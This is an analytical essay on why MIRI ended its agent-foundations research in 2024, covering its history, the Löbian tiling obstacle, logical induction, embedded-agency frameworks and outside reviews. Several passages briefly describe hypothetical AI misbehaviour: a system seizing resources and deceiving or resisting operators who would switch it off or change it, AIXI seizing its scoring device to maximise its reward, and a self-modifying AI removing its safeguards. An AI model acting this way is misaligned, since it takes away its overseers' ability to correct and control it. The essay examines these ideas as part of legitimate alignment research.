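# Why MIRI gave up agent-foundations research while its funding was secure, and what that shows

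## What is MIRI, and what was its agent-foundations research for?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to keep future AI systems from causing human extinction. For much of the 2010s its main work was agent foundations, mathematical and conceptual research on what it is to reason, decide and pursue goals, meant as groundwork for making very capable AI safe. In 2023 MIRI shifted its priority from research to policy and public communication, as it summarized in its April 2024 newsletter. The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to work independently, according to the newsletter *MIRI updates*, although MIRI held more than two years of reserves.

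### From speeding up AI to making it safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist and writer on the future of AI, founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted it to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner, assuming that a mind more intelligent than ours would also be more moral. The Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the tax forms of those years gave the purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, so they hoped for friendliness from early on. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky gave up the belief that friendliness would come by itself. The institute then turned to how to build a superintelligence that shares human values, which it called Friendly AI. According to MIRI's own history, the word "alignment" came more than a decade later.

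From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built a community. Yudkowsky had told a mailing list in 2003 that the institute needed extremely bright programmers, and that a book on rationality might attract them. The book apparently turned into a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, which led to the forum LessWrong in 2009. The institute came to see the forum as a key place to recruit. It also ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on future technology. Gifts were small by later standards. The investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–2006, and Timelines lists him as an important funder from then until 2015.

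After three months of planning, with advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI, the reverse of its change in 2023. Before the 2013 announcement, it had sold the Summit to Singularity University, handed its rationality training to a separate organisation and taken its present name. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, that year brought roughly as much public-facing research on Friendly AI as all earlier years together.

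In 2013, Yudkowsky described MIRI's plan to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in a talk recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*. MIRI would gather people who could map the theoretical problems between the present and a safe AI, and find enough money to pay them. On that account, MIRI would choose its work according to the problems and then raise money for it. But Yudkowsky was talking to a possible source of funds, and a year earlier Karnofsky had publicly explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. The remark is therefore weak evidence of what MIRI would do if the problems called for one course and funding favored another.

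In 2017 MIRI added an engineering-heavy programme, separate from its agent-foundations research. In 2020 it judged that the new programme had largely failed. Counting the 2017 addition, MIRI's move to policy in 2023 was its fifth lasting change of agenda, or about one every five years. Given this record, another change does not need an unusual explanation, such as a financial one.

### The people

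Yudkowsky became chair of MIRI's board in October 2023. MIRI explained at the time that the title reflected the large weight his views already had in its strategy. Nate Soares left Google in 2014 to join the institute, led it as executive director from 2015 and has been its president since 2023. He is the main author of most of the agent-foundations agenda, according to MIRI's *Our Team*. Malo Bourgon, who joined in 2012 and ran operations for years, took over from Soares as chief executive.

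Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were on the team that left. Garrabrant is a mathematician. "Logical Induction" (2016), on which he was the primary author, gives a method for assigning probabilities to logical statements. Demski looks for gaps in formal theories of rationality. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy.

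Yudkowsky and Soares lost hope in the research of a team they had set up themselves, which makes their verdict more informative than a new manager's would have been. They did not speak for everyone, however. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed so much about which technical research was promising that the board gave each of them a separate budget for it.

The public now knows the institute mainly for its warnings about AI. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly end human life.

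### Two approaches to alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, especially when it is more capable than they are. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the agenda that gave agent foundations its name, defines an aligned system slightly more strictly, as one that reliably pursues goals that are also beneficial. Soares and Fallenstein expected misalignment by default, even without malice, because more resources help with nearly any goal. A system with almost any goal therefore has a reason to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist operators who might switch it off or change it.

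Prosaic alignment is the attempt to solve this problem for AI built with present machine-learning methods, in which a system learns from data and rewards rather than following hand-written reasoning. Its supporters point out that these methods might reach human level without any new idea about how intelligence works, and that researchers can already write code and run experiments on them. MIRI's researchers mostly thought that nobody could align a superhuman system built this way without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Supporters replied that proving this impossible would require ruling out every approach anyone might ever try, and that no existing argument came close.

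Researchers in agent foundations pursued the deeper understanding directly. They studied questions that apply to any system that reasons and acts, whatever its hardware or training method, and produced definitions, theorems and toy models.

### Why theory had to come before engineering

Soares and Fallenstein began from the limits of testing. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that varies and selects candidate designs, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver that amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If Bird and Layzell had tested the algorithm only on a simulated board without radio waves, they would have had no warning that it could do this. A system smarter than its designers would find stranger ways to reach its goal, and one of them might be catastrophic.

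So even extensive test results had to come with a formal account of why the system should behave well. Soares and Fallenstein divided that account into a precise statement of the problem the system has to solve and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. The explanation must wait until someone builds the system, but researchers can work on the problem statement decades earlier, and Soares and Fallenstein gave that job to agent foundations.

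In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Soares looked for the missing parts of the statement by asking what researchers would still be unable to do if the task were far easier. For example, he asked what program you would run if you had a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, and the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible.

The theorist Marcus Hutter's AIXI was a known recipe for part of this. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produces its observations, and discards those its observations contradict. It weights the rest by simplicity, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and then takes the actions that those programs predict will earn the highest score. With unlimited computing power, AIXI handles any task in which its score comes from the environment and it cannot tamper with that score.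 If it can reach the scoring device, its best plan is probably to seize the device and set the score to the maximum.

The diamond example shows a further gap. AIXI's hypotheses are black boxes that only predict observations. Nothing in them is labeled "carbon atom", so the machine cannot count the diamond in a predicted future. Even a machine that could look inside its model would still need to identify diamond after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem ontology identification. AIXI is also outside the world it studies, whereas a real computer is part of the world and runs on its physics. Nobody had worked out what learning from experience means for a machine in that position.

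The agenda had six topics. One was realistic world-models, the subject of the diamond problem. Decision theory dealt with how an agent inside the world should choose, for instance when other agents much like it are choosing too. Work on logical uncertainty was needed because standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real computer may hold a program that prints the trillionth digit of pi without having run it, and still need to assign sensible probabilities to the possible answers. Vingean reflection was the study of how an agent can reason reliably about a more intelligent agent, such as its own successor. The other two topics were designs that tolerate their makers' mistakes and methods by which a machine could learn what people value.

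MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* compares this research to planning a Moon landing before anyone has invented calculus. A theorist might ask how fast, and at what angle, to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round Earth with no air. Nobody will fire real rockets out of cannons, but a civilisation that cannot answer the cannonball question will plot a course that misses the Moon, however good its engines are. On this view, logical uncertainty mattered because the best theories of rational choice described agents that no one could build, and so offered little guidance to people building real ones. The concern was not that an AI might cause an accident by doing bad arithmetic.

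Soares supported the argument with precedents. Turing and Church worked out a theory of computation before there were computers to use it on, Kolmogorov gave probability firm foundations after centuries of paradox, and Shannon described in 1950 how a machine could in principle play perfect chess. Soares picked these successes with hindsight. He and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields the application came before the theory, and based their case on the claim that this order is unacceptable where a mistake can kill people. MIRI also admitted that a theorist without calculus cannot easily tell a fruitful question from a dead end like the study of the aether.

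The chess example shows that the plan needed time above all. By Soares's count, 46 years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* said smarter-than-human AI might be 15 or 150 years away. Groundwork that takes decades to become useful is a reasonable bet across most of that range, but a poor one at the short end, even if every step of the case for theory is sound.

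### Evidence or money?

MIRI's stated reason for parting with the team was close to "shorter timelines", meaning earlier estimates of when AI will match or exceed human ability across most tasks. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review that also analyses companies' incentives to do each kind of safety research, repeats this reason, saying that the institute had grown pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. It is generally hard to know whether to take such explanations at face value in alignment research, which has no customers, few agreed tests of success, and a handful of donors who pay for much of it. If researchers choose their work based on evidence, we can learn something about a line of work from a prominent group's decision to drop it, but if they choose based on funding, we mostly learn about donors.

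A shortage of money is the usual explanation when a research group closes a programme, but MIRI seems to have had enough. It ran no fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025 because gifts received in 2020 and 2021 had made one unnecessary (MIRI, 2025). The case is a useful but imperfect test of money's influence, because money can affect a research agenda in at least three ways and full reserves are direct evidence about only one of them.

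The simplest financial reason for an organisation to cut work is that it cannot currently pay for everything. The signs are falling reserves, emergency appeals and cuts in several places at once.

A funder can influence even an organisation that has plenty in the bank, by attaching conditions to a grant or just making its preferences known. MIRI had a funder large enough for this to matter. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it had received more than $14.7 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, just under $0.9 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and just under $0.7 million from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy had given about nine-tenths of that total. However, Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, wrote in the discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser* that the institute seeks donors who will leave it free to try odd things,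 and does not expect money from those who want to buy a known product. This is an employee's description of a policy, and grant terms and correspondence would be better evidence of how far the policy held.

The influence of hoped-for gifts is harder to detect. Leaders may drift towards work they expect donors to like, without any donor asking and without quite noticing, and that year's accounts will still look healthy. In its 2025 appeal, MIRI wrote that it did not know how many past funders would also support its communications and governance work. An institute that had changed course to please its donors would probably have had a better idea. But the appeal came two years after the change, and MIRI's leaders may have had quite different expectations of donors in 2023.

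## How far had the research got by 2024?

If agent foundations research had stalled by 2024, MIRI's leaders had a reason to drop it that had nothing to do with donors. The researchers had proved one strong theorem, on logical uncertainty, and had worked out exactly why an agent has difficulty trusting its own successor. They had also invented several new ways of describing agents. But none of this was close to being used in a real AI system.

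### The tiling problem

An AI that can rewrite its own code could remove its safeguards, or build a successor without them. Researchers say a property *tiles* if an agent that has it has no motive to change it later, so it repeats over time like a tile across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines tiling through trust. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two may be the same machine at different times.

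Tiling was Demski's main research programme when he left MIRI. In the discussion of *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he explained that the hard part is trusting something at least as intelligent as yourself, rather than copying. You cannot predict such a thing in detail, he said, so you have to trust it on general principles, such as an understanding of its goals.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in 2013 for agents that act only on proofs. Take an agent that reasons in a formal system T, for instance Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) plus some axioms about its surroundings. It takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. Write □φ for the statement "T proves φ", which T itself can express. The agent is considering whether to switch on a smarter successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system T. It would like to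 reason as follows:

1. The successor will do an action b only if it finds a proof in T that b is safe.
2. So if the successor does b, then □(b is safe).
3. Whatever T proves is true, so b is safe.
4. So everything the successor does will be safe, and I can switch it on.

The agent can establish the first two steps by reading the successor's code. For the third, it needs T to prove □φ → φ, where φ is "b is safe". Although the agent already relies on T for everything else, this is more than a formality, because Martin Löb proved in 1955 that for any system T able to do basic arithmetic and reason about its own proofs, **if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ**.

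Löb's proof uses three facts about provability. (a) If T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable in T. (b) T can prove that if an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half. (c) T proves □φ → □□φ, where □φ means "T proves φ"; this is fact (a) stated inside T. The proof also needs a self-referring sentence ψ, of the kind Gödel constructed, that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if T proves ψ, then φ". Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

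1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), because of how we built ψ. By (a) and two uses of (b), T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. By (c), T proves □ψ → □□ψ. Together with the previous line, this gives □ψ → □φ.
3. We supposed that T proves □φ → φ, so T proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. By (a), T then proves □ψ, and line 3 gives φ.

T therefore supports the third step of the agent's reasoning about an action b only if T already proves that b is safe. The agent would have to check in advance everything the successor might do, and if it could do that, it would hardly need a smarter successor. Adding □φ → φ to T as a general rule would make T prove every statement, including 0 = 1 and "this disastrous action is safe". This difficulty is usually called the Löbian obstacle, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains.

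The agent in the toy model acted only on proofs in Peano arithmetic, which nobody expected of a real AI. The model mattered because it was the clearest existing description of a careful reasoner, and in the model such a reasoner could not approve of another reasoner as powerful as itself.

By 2024 there were several ways around the obstacle, but each had a drawback. An agent can add to T the axiom that everything T proves is true, which lets it trust a successor that uses T alone. That successor can only trust one that uses a still weaker system, however, so the chain eventually stops. Allowing the trust to continue forever risks what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. An agent that has to make sure somebody eventually presses a button concludes that its trustworthy successor will press it, and so leaves the button alone. If every successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses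 it.

Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar got furthest towards working software. In 2015 they extended HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs, so that it could infer φ from "φ is provable". To do this, they had to assume that certain enormous infinite sets exist, which in effect supplies the stronger axioms that each level of trust needs.

Critch (2016) found a constructive use for Löb's theorem. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate, and let φ be the statement that both cooperate. If φ is provable, each program can find the proof, so both cooperate and φ is true. This argument proves □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem φ is provable and the programs do cooperate. Critch proved a version for programs that search only through proofs of limited length, as any real program must. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is much more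 fragile, because it won't cooperate with the same strategy written in different code.

The other approach was to have agents reason with probabilities instead of proofs. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not apply to such agents, but he did not show that they tile. Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem even for updateless decision theory, a 2009 theory in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Their own paper sketches some tiling theorems, but they wrote it after the team had left MIRI, twelve years after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed the problem.

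### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory cannot supply the probabilities an agent needs to reason about mathematics under uncertainty. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement it follows from. So a perfect reasoner must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, or else sure that the digit is not a 7, without having calculated any digits.

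*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this demand with one that a limited reasoner can meet. It models the reasoner's beliefs as prices on a stock market. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence of a formal language. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow process releases theorems. By day n, it might have released everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in n characters or fewer.

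Traders buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader is a program whose time to work out each day's strategy is limited by a polynomial in the number of the day (say, its square or cube). Its holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with basic logic and the theorems released so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no trader exploits.

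For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem is proved, each share is worth $1, and the trader makes 50 cents a day from then on. The trader could never have lost more than it had spent by the day of the proof, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose neither φ nor ψ is provable, but "φ or ψ" is. If a share in φ costs 20 cents and a share in ψ costs 30, the pair costs 50 cents and is worth at least $1. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that this distinguishes the framework from a simple market in which shares pay out upon proof. Unprovable sentences can therefore keep sensible probabilities, with those of a sentence and its negation still adding up to 1. The paper calls the method the "crown jewel" of research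 on logical uncertainty.

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any such process of deduction. The proof requires the amount a trader buys or sells to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues combined the traders into a single "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and set each day's prices so that the supertrader had nothing to gain.

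Continuity also deals with the paradox of a sentence that is true exactly if its price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents the sentence is true and therefore too cheap, and at 60 cents it is false and therefore too expensive. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. With continuous traders, the prices of a sequence of such sentences converge to 50 cents, so closely that no trader can predict which side of 50 cents the price will fall on.

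The criterion implies many results, and most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the result were false. If the price of a sentence swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must converge. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. The inductor also learns patterns long before it can check them. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no general proof of this exists. By day n, the inductor learns to give a high probability to the program producing one of those outputs on the nth input, however many years the program would need to run. If the digits of pi have no pattern that a fast program could detect, the inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7".

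Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted a good reasoner in this position to have. They designed their algorithm to have only two, that it be computable and that no efficient trader be able to exploit it, and proved that ten more follow. One of the remaining five requires belief in a general law to approach certainty as confirming cases accumulate. No computable method can do this and also have consistent beliefs in the limit.

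The results on self-trust bear directly on tiling. Very roughly, if a logical inductor learned that it would later give φ a probability of at least p, it would give φ at least p now. An inductor that works with Peano arithmetic also becomes nearly certain that no contradiction will turn up in proofs of any length you can compute, though it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent. So a reasoner can have well-founded confidence in its own methods where Löb's theorem rules out a proof. But tiling is about what a successor will do, and a logical inductor only has beliefs. It does not choose actions, or even what to think about.

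Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power because it has to account for an ever longer list of possible traders. Nearly all of its good properties hold only eventually, and better programming can't completely fix this. For example, nobody can compute a deadline by which the price of any given provable sentence will come within a chosen distance of $1 and stay there. If you could, you could find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the sentence were provable, you would eventually find the proof. If it weren't, its price would settle below $1 and eventually miss a deadline. But Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide in general what arithmetic proves.

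### Frameworks for agents inside the world

After 2016 the public work moved from theorems about reasoning to the question of what an agent is. In *Embedded Agency*, first published in 2018, Demski and Garrabrant asked what goes wrong with theories of rational choice when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. They divided the difficulties into four questions: how such an agent should make decisions, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can hand over to a successor (the tiling problem), and how it can keep its own parts from working against it.

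One puzzle in *Embedded Agency* shows how strange the first difficulty is. An agent that knows its own code can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for proofs of what it would get from each and takes the better option. Let φ be "if I take the 5, I get $5, and if I take the 10, I get nothing". If the agent proves φ, it takes the 5. The first half of φ is then true, and so is the second, because in logic an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true. This proves □φ → φ (if φ is provable, then φ is true), so by Löb's theorem φ is provable, and an agent that finds this proof first will take the $5. *Embedded Agency* made it much clearer that nobody knew what "if I took the 10" should mean for an agent that can work out its own behaviour, but it did not provide an answer.

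Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, address where an agent stops and its environment begins. MIRI (2020) presented them as a successor to the standard picture, in which an agent and an environment persist through time and exchange inputs and outputs over a fixed channel. A Cartesian frame is a table whose rows are the things an agent could do and whose columns are the things the environment could do. Each cell contains the world that results. If a particular door is shut in every world in some row, the agent can make sure it is shut. You can draw different tables for the same worlds, with a whole team as the agent in one and a single member in another. Garrabrant used such tables to define what it means for one agent to be part of another. But someone has to fill in the rows first, and the framework has no rule for finding out what a given physical system "could" do.

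Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets in 2021 to study how to infer what comes before what in time from statistical data, without already knowing which variables to look at. For example, you can describe each of the four possible results of two coin tosses by two independent factors, the first toss and the second. Garrabrant defined the *history* of a variable as the smallest set of factors that determines its value. The history of "the first coin is heads" contains only the first toss, whereas the history of "the coins match" contains both. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. Garrabrant proved that the histories of two variables share no factor exactly when the variables are statistically independent however you bias the factors. "The first coin is heads" and "the coins match" are independent if the coins are fair, but they can become dependent if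 the coins are biased, because both involve the first toss. The theory in this form covers only finite sets and is far from describing an agent that learns about a physical world.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for a reasoner whose hypotheses may all be wrong. A standard Bayesian learner has guarantees only if one of its hypotheses is true, but an agent cannot completely describe a world that contains the agent itself. In infra-Bayesianism a hypothesis can be incomplete, for example "every even-numbered bit will be 0, and the odd ones could be anything". Formally, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set. MIRI was interested mainly because the approach seemed to apply to many problems at once, including decision theory and reasoning about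 oneself. It left open how to do the calculations efficiently in worlds of realistic size, and whether we would want an AI to plan for the worst case.

MIRI named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of 2020. It argued that research often gets stuck because people look at a problem in the wrong way or have no simple formalism for testing their intuitions. On that view a good framework is real progress, but it is harder to check than a theorem because its value depends on what people later do with it. Demski admitted that one of the pieces he picked as his best from that year could be read as merely explaining the 2016 result.

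### What outsiders thought of it

Open Philanthropy made the most thorough outside assessment in 2016, when it asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months and received five, all on agent foundations. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the results that had been written up, with two advisers on each. The foundation also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who was responsible for the foundation's work on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

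Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. Their strong consensus was that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

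The reviewers disagreed on some points. Fallenstein and Kumar's work on HOL impressed its outside reviewer, who thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it. That was the paper's only external review, though it also had two internal ones, according to Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). A draft by Kosoy got very mixed reviews. Some advisers thought a version of MIRI's approach could be quite valuable if pursued well. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this might be because he understood them better.

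There are good reasons to treat the review as weak evidence about the whole programme's quality. At the foundation's request, the selection leaned towards newer staff. MIRI had not yet written a paper on logical induction, which it thought its most impressive result, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation. Open Philanthropy and its advisers also started from a hunch that safety research does best close to cutting-edge AI development, which counts against pure theory. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Soares (2016) still called the reviews "a very valuable record". If MIRI's prediction was right, we can learn little about the work from the reviews, but in that case MIRI also had no outside evidence that the work was good.

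In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years. A main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's logical induction result by a researcher whom the machine-learning community generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research. On balance, its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical that the research was valuable, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had a real chance of turning out to be extremely valuable.

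After 2017, the case against agent foundations was mostly about its relevance. The advisers' consensus in 2016 was conditional on deep learning producing advanced AI within 20 years, and by 2024 MIRI's own leaders expected something like that. Nobody seems to have repeated the review for the later frameworks. Outsiders could not have reviewed most of MIRI's other research from those years, because MIRI kept it private by default.

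The most favorable assessment came from Duncan Sabien, the MIRI employee who answered questions about the 2025 fundraiser. He thought the Agent Foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time", and said that it had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. This was a personal opinion of colleagues' work, given while MIRI was asking for money, so it calls for some caution. But MIRI had already parted with the team and gained little by praising it. Sabien was judging the team by its influence on how people think about agents, and by that standard he is probably right. Open Philanthropy's advisers were asking whether the work would make AI safer, so both verdicts can be correct.

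### Solved, clarified and unused

Of the six topics in the 2014 agenda, only logical uncertainty had something like a solution. Researchers knew what good reasoning about unproved mathematics could look like and that a computer could in principle do it, but not how to do it quickly or how to decide which questions deserve the effort. On tiling, they understood precisely why the obvious approach fails and had found a few ways around the problem that worked for idealised agents. In decision theory, they had stated the puzzles more precisely but had no agreed account of what would happen if an agent acted differently. Nobody could yet have written the program for the diamond machine of 2015, even with unlimited computing power.

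No AI developer is known to have used any of these results to train a system or to check that one was safe. Fallenstein and Kumar's code did run, but inside a proof checker. Demski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tiling theorems had "a long way to go" before they could offer significant practical advice. The researchers hoped to begin with abstract rationality, where the problems are easiest, and then make the theorems more realistic.

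In its original argument, MIRI had allowed decades for theory to become useful, and logical induction was not yet eight years old when the team left. A research programme that has produced one major theorem and a set of well-posed problems after a decade could be doing well by the standards of mathematics and still have no chance of finishing before the arrival of the systems it was meant for.

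## What did MIRI wind down, and what replaced it?

MIRI wound down two research programmes, three and a half years apart. In December 2020 it gave up on the engineering-heavy 2017 research directions, which had been its largest programme until then. The agent-foundations work continued until June 2024. The 2020 judgement did not cover agent foundations, though people often think it did.

### The 2017 research directions

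By early 2017 MIRI's senior staff thought that human-level AI could arrive sooner than they had assumed. *2017 Updates and Strategy* announced that they would spend the year on some very preliminary lines of research, keep them private until at least late 2017, and decide in the autumn how much more to put into them. They expanded the work for nearly three years.

Most of what outsiders know about this research comes from MIRI's *2018 Update*, which Soares signed. The ideas were his, Yudkowsky's and Benya Fallenstein's. They wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern AI. In gradient descent, a program starts with a network of more or less random numbers, measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, and changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions the network can be very capable, although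 nobody chose its inner workings or can easily read them. MIRI wanted the alternative to apply as broadly but produce systems people could understand and direct, and accepted that it might be slower and harder to use.

The researchers also looked for parts of thinking that a program could do transparently without going back to hand-written rules. They tried to turn some of the deeper alignment problems into software experiments as well. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language whose strict rules let a computer catch many mistakes before a program runs.

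Soares described this work as the same sort of problem MIRI had always worked on, approached from new angles, which is probably one reason people confuse the two programmes. Both aimed at what he called deconfusion, which means being able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. Their results also overlapped somewhat, as Soares came across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem while he was concentrating on the new directions.

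The main practical difference was that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work, whereas agent foundations needed an unusual kind of mathematician, so MIRI could now grow quickly. At the end of 2017, its best fundraising year up to then, it set out to add about ten research staff in two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth was about to join, which would bring the research team to 20, according to MIRI (2019).

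By 2018 MIRI kept most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares explained the policy by comparing MIRI's ideas first to interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. This guarantees that the error stays within known limits but does not speed up the calculation. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be like that, he thought it should spread them as widely as possible. But they might instead be like probability theory, which the people who invented machine learning relied on heavily, even though you can program an image classifier without thinking much about it. Ideas of that kind might help others build dangerous AI sooner, and Soares did not think anyone could tell in advance which kind MIRI would find.

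MIRI expected secrecy to speed up its research overall, because researchers could follow an idea without first working out whether it was dangerous. It also expected secrecy to make it harder to attract staff, feedback and donations. But after years of working this way, Demski wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that this seemed to slow it down significantly. He was also unsure what would happen if MIRI did come up with something good enough.

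In 2018 Soares wrote that no one involved expected the research to die soon. At the end of 2019 he reported that progress was slower than expected but steady, and that he expected exciting results "reasonably soon". A year later he wrote that the project had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders can't tell either, because they haven't seen the work.

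MIRI wound the programme down gradually. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments. The pandemic had sent much of the team to the countryside that March, but MIRI did not blame the disruption. It thought living and working together had made researchers quicker to notice when they should change course.

Years later, in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, Sabien said "the research push of 2020/2021" was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. Sabien described it as an ambitious project with many people working on a speculative idea, which fits the 2017 directions. The dates fit less well, so Sabien may have meant a later attempt.

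### Agent foundations in second place

Agent foundations was still a major focus in 2017, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), and several mathematically minded researchers joined that year, including Demski. A third agenda, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, shrank in 2017. MIRI had begun it only in 2016 and found it less obviously tractable than its other work. The researchers on it moved to other projects.

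Garrabrant led the agent-foundations research. Each year MIRI predicted how much public progress it would make on each topic, then graded the result from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). In MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), Garrabrant gave the 2018 work on decision theory a 2, after predicting a 3. Work on world-models, which studies how an agent can model a world that contains it, got a 1 (he had predicted a 3), and so did work on trusting successors and other delegates (he had predicted a 2). World-models had scored a 5 in both 2015 and 2016, the years of logical induction. The grades cover only public work, and more of the 2018 research stayed private than Garrabrant had expected, but they still suggest that the programme's most productive period was over before MIRI's leaders lost confidence in it.

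MIRI gave up on the 2017 directions in December 2020 but kept the agent-foundations team. The team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI made no effort to expand it.

MIRI's own history lists agent foundations as its main focus from 2013 and engineering-heavy work as its main focus from 2017 to 2020. By 2024 agent foundations had been secondary for about seven years, and MIRI's leaders had been maintaining rather than expanding the programme they ended that year. An explanation of why MIRI stopped putting agent foundations first should therefore start in 2017, when its leaders thought they had found something better.

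### From regrouping to policy

After December 2020 MIRI had no main line of research. Its leaders considered hosting many approaches within MIRI, committing to a new one, or continuing parts of the 2017 work in another form. In practice they spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, debating with others in the field and writing up their bleak views. They also helped set up an office that other organisations working on AI risk could share.

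In November 2021, MIRI announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which offered more than $1 million in bounties for a dataset that could train AI models to show more of their inner workings. MIRI was short of people who could run projects without much supervision, so it also hoped the money would attract someone able to build an organisation around the task.

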